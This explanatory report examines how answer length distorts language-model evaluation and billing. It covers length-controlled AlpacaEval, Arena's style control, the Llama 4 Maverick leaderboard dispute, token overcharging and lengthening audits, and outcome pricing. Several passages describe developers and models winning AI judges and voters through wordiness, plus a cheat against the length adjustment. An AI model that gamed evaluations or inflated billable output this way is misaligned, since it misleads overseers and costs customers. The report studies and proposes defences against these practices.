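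On AIME 2025, which was harder, two of the models kept improving as their answers grew longer. The largest went from 13.3% to 21.5%. The best length therefore depends on the problem as well as the model, and larger models may peak at a different length. The best penalty strength also varied, so developers have to find it by trial and error.

Nohara and colleagues had each model attempt every problem many times. When the models reasoned at greater length, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual attempts differed from it more often. An invented example with ten attempts at each of two problems shows how accuracy can fall when both happen.

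| Reasoning | Problem A, correct attempts | Problem B, correct attempts | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 9 | 1 | 50% | On A only |
| Long | 5 | 4 | 45% | On both |

A system that makes many attempts and picks the most common answer could benefit from reasoning that is too long for a system that answers only once.

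## Adjusting chatbot rankings for length

Developers often judge a training method by the finished model's place in a public ranking. Each vote or AI judge's preference counts toward that place, which brings the developer publicity. If the voters or the judge favor long answers, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it wordier.

The best-known ranking is Arena, a voting site that began as Chatbot Arena and went by LMArena in 2025. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. On this kind of scale, as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the site and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

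The leading models have very similar scores. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, lists the first-place model at 1,527 points and the tenth at 1,501 in mid-November. At that gap, the first model would win about 54% of votes against the tenth. The seventh and tenth models are two points apart, so a small effect of length on the votes could change their order.

### AlpacaEval's win rate at equal length

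AlpacaEval uses an AI judge instead of voters. A model answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The benchmark's creators did not adjust for length at first, because people in their data had shown preferences similar to the judge's. But once AlpacaEval became a public ranking, developers could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

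Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of winning = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + P),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. M is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and P adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The regression estimates φ, the strength of the length effect, separately for each model.

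To get the adjusted figure, they set the length term to zero and average over the prompts:

length-controlled win rate = average of logistic(M + P).

Suppose that for an invented model and prompt, M is −0.5, P is 0.1 and φ is 1.

| Model's answer, compared with the baseline's | Length term | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.76 | 24% |
| Same length | 0 | 40% |
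| One standard deviation longer | +0.76 | 59% |
| Two standard deviations longer | +0.96 | 64% |

The adjustment counts this prompt as 40%, however long the actual answer is. A model that seemed to beat the baseline by writing more would therefore fall behind it.

Dubois and colleagues then tested how much a developer could change the score with a single instruction. They asked several models to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible.

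| Model | Concise | Concise, adjusted | Standard | Standard, adjusted | Detailed | Detailed, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |

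GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to about ten, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15 points to 12, so asking it for more detail still raised its score. The remaining differences are not necessarily bias, because a concise answer may omit something useful despite the instruction, and a fair judge should then mark it down.

The adjustment also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Three open models that wrote longer answers than the baseline fell eight places each. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that developers of open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

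As evidence that the new ranking was better, they report that its correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for length, so the higher correlation suggests that the AI judge had come closer to human voters, but not that the ranking was free of length bias.

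The adjustment also created a way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and keep only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted one was 25.9%. They responded by penalizing large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary one.

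### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls the method style control. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of the answer in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature enters as

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count),

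which LMSYS then normalizes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates one coefficient per feature for all models together, and the adjusted ranking uses only what remains as each model's own strength.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the other features. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of the votes. A model with that advantage in every comparison would gain about 43 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. The coefficient may have changed since 2024, although LMArena (2025) found its style coefficients fairly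 stable over time.

Formatting and length are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. The table shows how the choice of features affected four models' overall ranks.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
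| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting raised Claude 3 Opus's ranking more than adjusting for length did, even though length had the larger coefficient. Adjusting for length alone would have left it four places lower than adjusting for both did.

Style seems to matter less in predicting individual votes. In an analysis of 140,000 Arena votes, Liu (2026) found that word count was the strongest style predictor, but that style explained only about 4% of the variation. Length can still have a large effect on rank, because a ranking averages thousands of votes and the random differences between them largely cancel out. By the 2024 coefficient, length would explain less than 2% of the variation in votes and still be worth those 43 points.

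### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta's model Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public. They soon noticed that the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site.

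LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to test the public version and update its policies. The model's published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version did worse in LMArena's testing than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

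Meta had some defense, since the site did not specifically forbid customized versions and Meta had labelled this one experimental, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta described it as a version optimized for chat, one of several it was trying. Nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between the two models, so we can't tell from the gap in their scores how much the extra length helped.

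The case does show why a fixed list of features can become outdated. The 2024 version of style control covered length and formatting but not emojis. In the same month as the dispute, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji counts and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a public score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the new version.

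### What the rankings do in 2026

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and its other rankings, such as those for images and web development, in a single version. The adjusted version was the default for text in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores. The page lists the same score for the leading model as the November summary, so the close scores at the top probably already include the adjustment. In that case, they are only as reliable as the adjustment's coefficients. If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals', a 5% error in the length coefficient would shift its score by about two points, the gap between seventh and tenth place.

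The search ranking is an exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site made unadjusted scores the default for search in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two other biases in votes it had started to collect during ordinary conversations. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company.

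Arena has also begun to rely less on votes. Its ranking of AI agents, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. Wordier answers should help an agent less on these signals than in a vote, though developers can try to optimize for each signal too.

Other rankings also report answer length or adjust for it. Dubois and colleagues list each model's average answer length beside its two win rates. Arena's 2025 release of votes includes token counts, so outsiders can fit their own length adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival voting site that also uses style control.

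### Useful detail and features left out

An adjusted score estimates how a model would rank if all answers were equally long, but users read answers at the length the model writes them. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers that are more often correct.

Suppose two models are equal to a third, except that their answers are one standard deviation longer. One uses the extra words to check its work, which gains it 60 points from voters. The other adds pleasant filler, which gains it 26. Style control subtracts 43 points from each.

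| Model | Lead over the brief model in raw votes | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, checks its work | 60 | 17 |
| Longer, adds filler | 26 | −17 |

The adjustment correctly puts the filler below the brief answers, but it also removes most of the credit for checking. AlpacaEval's separate coefficient for each model does not avoid this problem and could make it worse. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the regression will estimate a large φ for that model, and setting the length term to zero will lower its win rate more.

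A better test would vary answer length at random before people vote, so that length could not simply reflect how much information the model could provide. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials.

Developers can also try to raise a chatbot's ranking through features that the regression omits, a form of the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe in training. Adding each new feature to the regression only partly solves this problem. Arena warns that a positive tone may go with better answers, so adjusting for tone, like adjusting for length, could remove deserved credit.

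Private testing makes it easier to exploit features that the adjustment omits. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to critics of the practice, says that any developer may submit as many private variants as the site has capacity for, and that larger labs naturally submit more. A developer that tests ten variants and releases the most popular one selects for whatever voters like, including habits nobody has thought to measure. Since September 2025, the site has marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes after release. These votes can correct a score inflated by luck, but not one inflated by an appealing style.

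*Style Outweighs Substance* compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. Removing the effect of length from a judge's preferences would not by itself make them a good measure of substance.

### Rankings with a stated length limit

Another approach is to put a length limit in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added one to 802 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, leaving out three that already had one. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The baseline answers also came from these models and consistently met the limits.

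Setting a length limit in the prompt removes the need to estimate what would have happened at equal length. If someone asks when the library closes and allows ten words, a plain eight-word answer fits and a padded 21-word one does not. An evaluator can count an answer that exceeds the limit as a loss. Among answers within the limit, a model can gain only by using the allowed words better, so it gets full credit for useful detail that fits.

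The limit also changes what the ranking measures. Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't state a length, and a model might write concisely when told to but pad its answers the rest of the time. A limit set by the shortest of three answers may also be too low for a prompt that needs a full explanation, while a generous limit would leave room for padding.

Keeping to a length is also a separate skill from writing well. *LIFEBench* (2025) tests it with requests for lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. On one type of instruction, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 99.5 out of 100 for length, while o1-mini averaged 89.7. These scores are based on length, so a model could do well on them by padding. A ranking under length limits therefore needs a judge of content as well as a word count, and that judge may still favor the longer of two answers that both meet the limit.

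## Charging customers by the token

A longer answer may win more votes, but it also costs the customer more. Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge businesses and developers a fixed price per token. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the price for leading reasoning models at tens of dollars per million tokens. Customers usually pay for hidden reasoning too. At $20 per million tokens, a ten-token answer about a library's closing time costs a fiftieth of a cent, but 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it would add four cents.

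The provider, the company that runs the model and bills the customer, earns the difference between the price of a token and the cost of generating it. If a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $6 to generate, every extra million brings in $4 of profit. If the provider charges for a million tokens it never generated, it keeps the full $10. The customer pays more in both cases, and benefits only if the extra text or reasoning is useful. The provider is often not the model's developer, because many smaller companies resell access to other companies' models.

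### Wordy models, lengthened answers and false counts

A large bill can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Did the model generate the extra tokens? | Is the token count correct? | Does the provider intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wordy because of its training | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The provider lengthens answers on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
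| The provider misstates the count | No | No | Usually |

Checking the token count would reveal neither a wordy model nor deliberate lengthening, because the count is correct in both cases.

### "Damascus" as two tokens or four

A provider can misstate the token count without changing the answer, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus", generated as "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" instead and charge for four tokens rather than two.

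They model the transaction as follows:

customer's gain = value of the text − price of the reported tokens

provider's gain = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the answer − cost of preparing a false report.

The same text can be divided into tokens in different ways, but the division a provider reports changes neither the text's value to the customer nor the cost of generating it. The provider therefore gains by reporting more tokens whenever the false report brings in more than it costs to prepare. The customer can't prove an overcharge because they see only the text and the reported tokens.

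Competition can make the problem worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens as it used. Customers would pay the same total at either provider, but the lower advertised price would attract more of them to the dishonest one.

As a safeguard, providers could be required to disclose the probability the model gave to each token, so that customers could challenge a division of the text that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the plausible-looking division with the most tokens is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding that division. On a small Llama model, a simple method overcharged by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens, and by 0.28% when the range was narrower. The experiments measured what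 a provider could do and did not examine any company's bills.

### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. If some ways of splitting a text into tokens cost more than others, a provider could gain by reporting a more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. In their model, a bill is the sum of its tokens' prices, and every character is itself a possible token. A provider could therefore report any word one character at a time, so a token's price must equal the total price of its characters. If all characters have the same price, charging by the character is the only such scheme that removes the incentive to misreport.

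If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and its tokens average four characters, charging $2.50 per million characters instead would keep its average income the same.

| Reported division of "Damascus" | Price of a million copies, by the token | Price of a million copies, by the character |
|---|---|---|
| Dam, ascus | $20 | $20 |
| Da, ma, s, cus | $40 | $20 |

If a provider charged by the character, its costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from one answer to another. In a test with a small Llama model, a provider with a 20% margin would have made a profit on 92% of answers. The unprofitable ones had fewer characters per token than average, as answers in languages other than English often do. This pricing would also reward providers for developing models that fit more text into each token.

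This scheme still charges for length, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, and a provider could earn more by making its model wordier. Fixing the folio at 72 words had the same limitation, since it stopped solicitors from earning more by writing in larger letters but not by using more words. Customers also can't check the character count of reasoning that is hidden from them.

### Audits that rely on the provider's evidence

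Another approach is to keep token prices and check the counts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose giving a trusted auditor access to the model's token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the reported count. The difference, E, updates a running score that starts at 1:

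new score = old score × (1 + λ × E).

The number λ sets how strongly each answer affects the score. An honest provider's differences average zero, so its score should not tend to rise. The auditor flags a provider whose score passes 20, which keeps the chance of flagging an honest one at 5% or less. With λ at 0.07, the value used for a Llama model, a provider that added exactly three tokens to every answer would pass 20 after 16 answers, and one that added a single token would pass it after 45. Real differences vary from answer to answer, which can delay detection. In tests on simulated providers, the audit caught misreporting within about 70 answers and flagged no honest provider.

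Hoque and colleagues describe two other proposals from 2025 that deal with hidden reasoning. In CoIn, the provider commits to a record of the reasoning, divided into blocks. An auditor samples blocks and checks whether their meaning fits the rest of the reasoning and the answer. PALACE predicts the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer, and flags bills that differ greatly from the prediction.

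Hoque and colleagues object that none of these audits verifies how many tokens the model generated for a given request. Reasoning can be on topic without being part of the model's work, and a correct average can hide errors in individual bills. The provider also supplies much of the evidence, including the reasoning record in CoIn and the data that trains PALACE's predictor. In simulations, a dishonest provider could pass each of the three audits while overstating its token counts by half or more.

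Hoque and colleagues suggest relying on evidence that the provider doesn't control. Secure hardware could count the tokens and issue a signed receipt, which would settle disputes over how to divide visible text into tokens. For hidden reasoning, a provider could still feed padded text into the hardware and get a valid receipt, so the receipt would also have to cover the model's computation, or an independent party would have to run the request again. They did not build any of these systems, and the cost of using them at scale is unknown. They also exclude unnecessary reasoning that a model really did generate, which they consider a problem of efficiency rather than honesty.

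Evidence from actual bills is limited. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to OpenAI's own service and to ten gateways, companies that offer several developers' models through one account. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their published prices implied, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

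The researchers calculated the expected charges from the token counts that the gateways reported, so a bill could be rated accurate even if the count was false. One gateway with an accurate bill reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's service did for nearly the same input. It may have used a different model, lengthened the answers or misstated the count, and there is no way to tell which from the bill.

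### An audit of 15 services

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied deliberate lengthening. A provider controls everything between the customer's prompt and the model's answer, so it can encourage longer answers at several points without telling the customer. The researchers tried five ways of doing this on four open models. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell by only about two percentage points across the five. A customer who checked only whether answers were correct would probably not notice.

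Their audit, published in September 2026, needs no access to the model. The auditor sends a question, then sends it again separately with a request to elaborate. An ordinary answer should become much longer, but one the provider has already lengthened should grow little. At each point in an answer, a model assigns some probability to stopping. The first push towards length lowers this probability sharply, which leaves later pushes little room to lower it further.

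Each question receives a score, as in these invented cases.

| Plain question | With a request to elaborate | Increase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 250 tokens | More than 60% | 0 |
| 600 tokens | 750 tokens | 60% or less | 1 |
| 600 tokens | 580 tokens | None | 2 |

The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3. In tests on the open models, the audit detected lengthening 85% of the time on average. This average covers providers that lengthen anywhere from none to all of their answers, so detection was better for those that did it often. False positives averaged under 2%, though the rate reached 7.3% for one model given an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

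The researchers then audited 15 third-party services that offered OpenAI models, and flagged seven.

| Advertised model | Services audited | Services flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 1 |
| Codex-auto-review | 1 | 0 |

With a false-positive rate of 2%, honest services would be very unlikely to produce seven flags out of 15. But that rate comes from smaller open models, and the newer OpenAI models may respond differently to a request to elaborate. All seven flags involved GPT-5.4 or later, and six of the seven services scored exactly 3, the minimum for a flag. A model that is wordy because of its training might also have little room to elaborate. Auditing OpenAI's own service with the same questions would have helped show whether the models or the resellers caused the flags, but the published results cover only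 third-party services.

Chen and colleagues say a flag does not prove intent. Their definition of inflation covers any undisclosed change that increases billable output, even one the provider made to improve its answers. They recommend investigating a flag and repeating the audit before accusing anyone.

### Do developers lengthen answers to raise revenue?

None of these studies shows that a leading developer has trained a model to write longer answers in order to raise revenue. The 15 services audited were resellers, and the experiments on false counts used simulated providers. Growth in answer length during training is weak evidence of such a motive, since reward models and training algorithms can cause it on their own. A developer that charges by the token still has less reason to correct wordiness, whatever its cause.

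A provider can also gain openly by using more reasoning than a task is worth. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents and the provider charges 25% more than its costs.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Customer's gain | Provider's profit | Combined gain |
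|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Long | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

Long reasoning quadruples the provider's profit but halves the customer's gain. The customer stays because the only rival is less efficient and offers a gain of at most about $0.38. Competition therefore limits a provider's overuse of reasoning but doesn't always prevent it. In experiments with open models, this overuse cost the market up to 19% of its possible value. The researchers propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and payment depends on how much more value the winner offers than the runner-up. Reasoning that costs more than it is worth would weaken a provider's bid.

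Customers can also change the settings when a model reasons too much. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models a provider that sets the token price and the default amount of reasoning together, knowing that users may accept the default, change it or leave.

### Why providers may prefer shorter answers

Many people pay a flat subscription rather than a price per token. The provider earns the same however much the model writes, so each extra token reduces its profit. The table compares an invented $20 subscription with a price of $10 per million tokens, assuming a million tokens cost the provider $5.

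| Tokens generated in a month | Profit from the subscription | Profit from charging by the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $15 | $5 |
| 3 million | $5 | $15 |
| 5 million | −$5 | $25 |

Flat fees can reward too little work. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point to complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that these changes increased Anthropic's profit by saving tokens, though they call this evidence preliminary. The changes also made the tool faster, so saving money may not have been the main purpose.

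Limited computing capacity also discourages padding. When a provider's servers are full, padding one customer's answer doesn't increase the total number of tokens sold, and it makes other customers wait, some of whom may leave. Many providers also set usage limits, which customers reach sooner when the model is wordy.

Customers who compare the cost of a finished task put further pressure on length. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner advised this in November 2026, because the price per token ignores how many tokens a model uses and how often it succeeds. According to the same article, an AI agent uses roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply, and its use can vary 30-fold between attempts at the same task. If customers repeat failed attempts until one succeeds, the average cost is

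cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate.

Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so a completed task costs 25 cents. Another costs half as much per token but uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time, so a completed task costs 40 cents. A customer who compared only token prices would choose the second model, which costs more per completed task. Nexithon Technologies also cites a study in which keeping the same models but changing the software that coordinates their work cut the cost per task by 41%.

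### Payment by result

Some providers now charge only when the AI completes a task. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has offered this to some major customers for work such as handling support requests. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which 23% of companies building AI products charged by result, up from 18% six months earlier.

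A provider that charges by result rather than by token pays for wasted tokens itself. Rike and Buchanan report that the software company Intercom charged $0.99 for each customer-support conversation its AI agent resolved, although it expected each one to cost $1.21. Intercom could reduce this expected loss of 22 cents per resolution by using fewer tokens. The company's chief executive says the agent later became profitable.

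Longer output can also reduce the number of results a customer has time to check. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models an AI agent that attempts no more tasks than an employee can review, with the provider receiving 20% of the value of verified work. If the employee has 40 hours a week and each review takes 20 minutes, the agent can complete at most 120 tasks a week. If padding adds ten minutes to each review, the limit falls to 80 and the provider earns less.

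When customers pay by result, it is hard to decide what counts as one. A support conversation may end because the agent solved the problem or because the customer gave up, and a provider paid per resolution has a reason to count both. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* suggests that moving away from subscriptions may be complicated for software companies.

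*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, defines success on each user request by an average of 7.6 criteria. Software can check some of them, but an AI judge scores others, such as whether the evidence supports a recommendation. If a judge were right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake on about a third of tasks with eight criteria. The customer and provider could then disagree about the bill.

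Because careful checking costs money, a contract may still base part of the payment on length. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment with a contract designed to make a provider use the best of three models when the customer can't see which one wrote the answer. The contract treats length as a free but rough sign of quality. It pays $0.03 for an answer of at least 250 tokens without inspection, and $0.47 for a shorter answer if a costly inspection finds it good. The customer did 14% better than under the best simpler contract, which paid by length alone. But the calculation assumes that each model writes long answers at a fixed rate. A provider that could make a cheap model wordier would collect the $0.03 without improving the answer.
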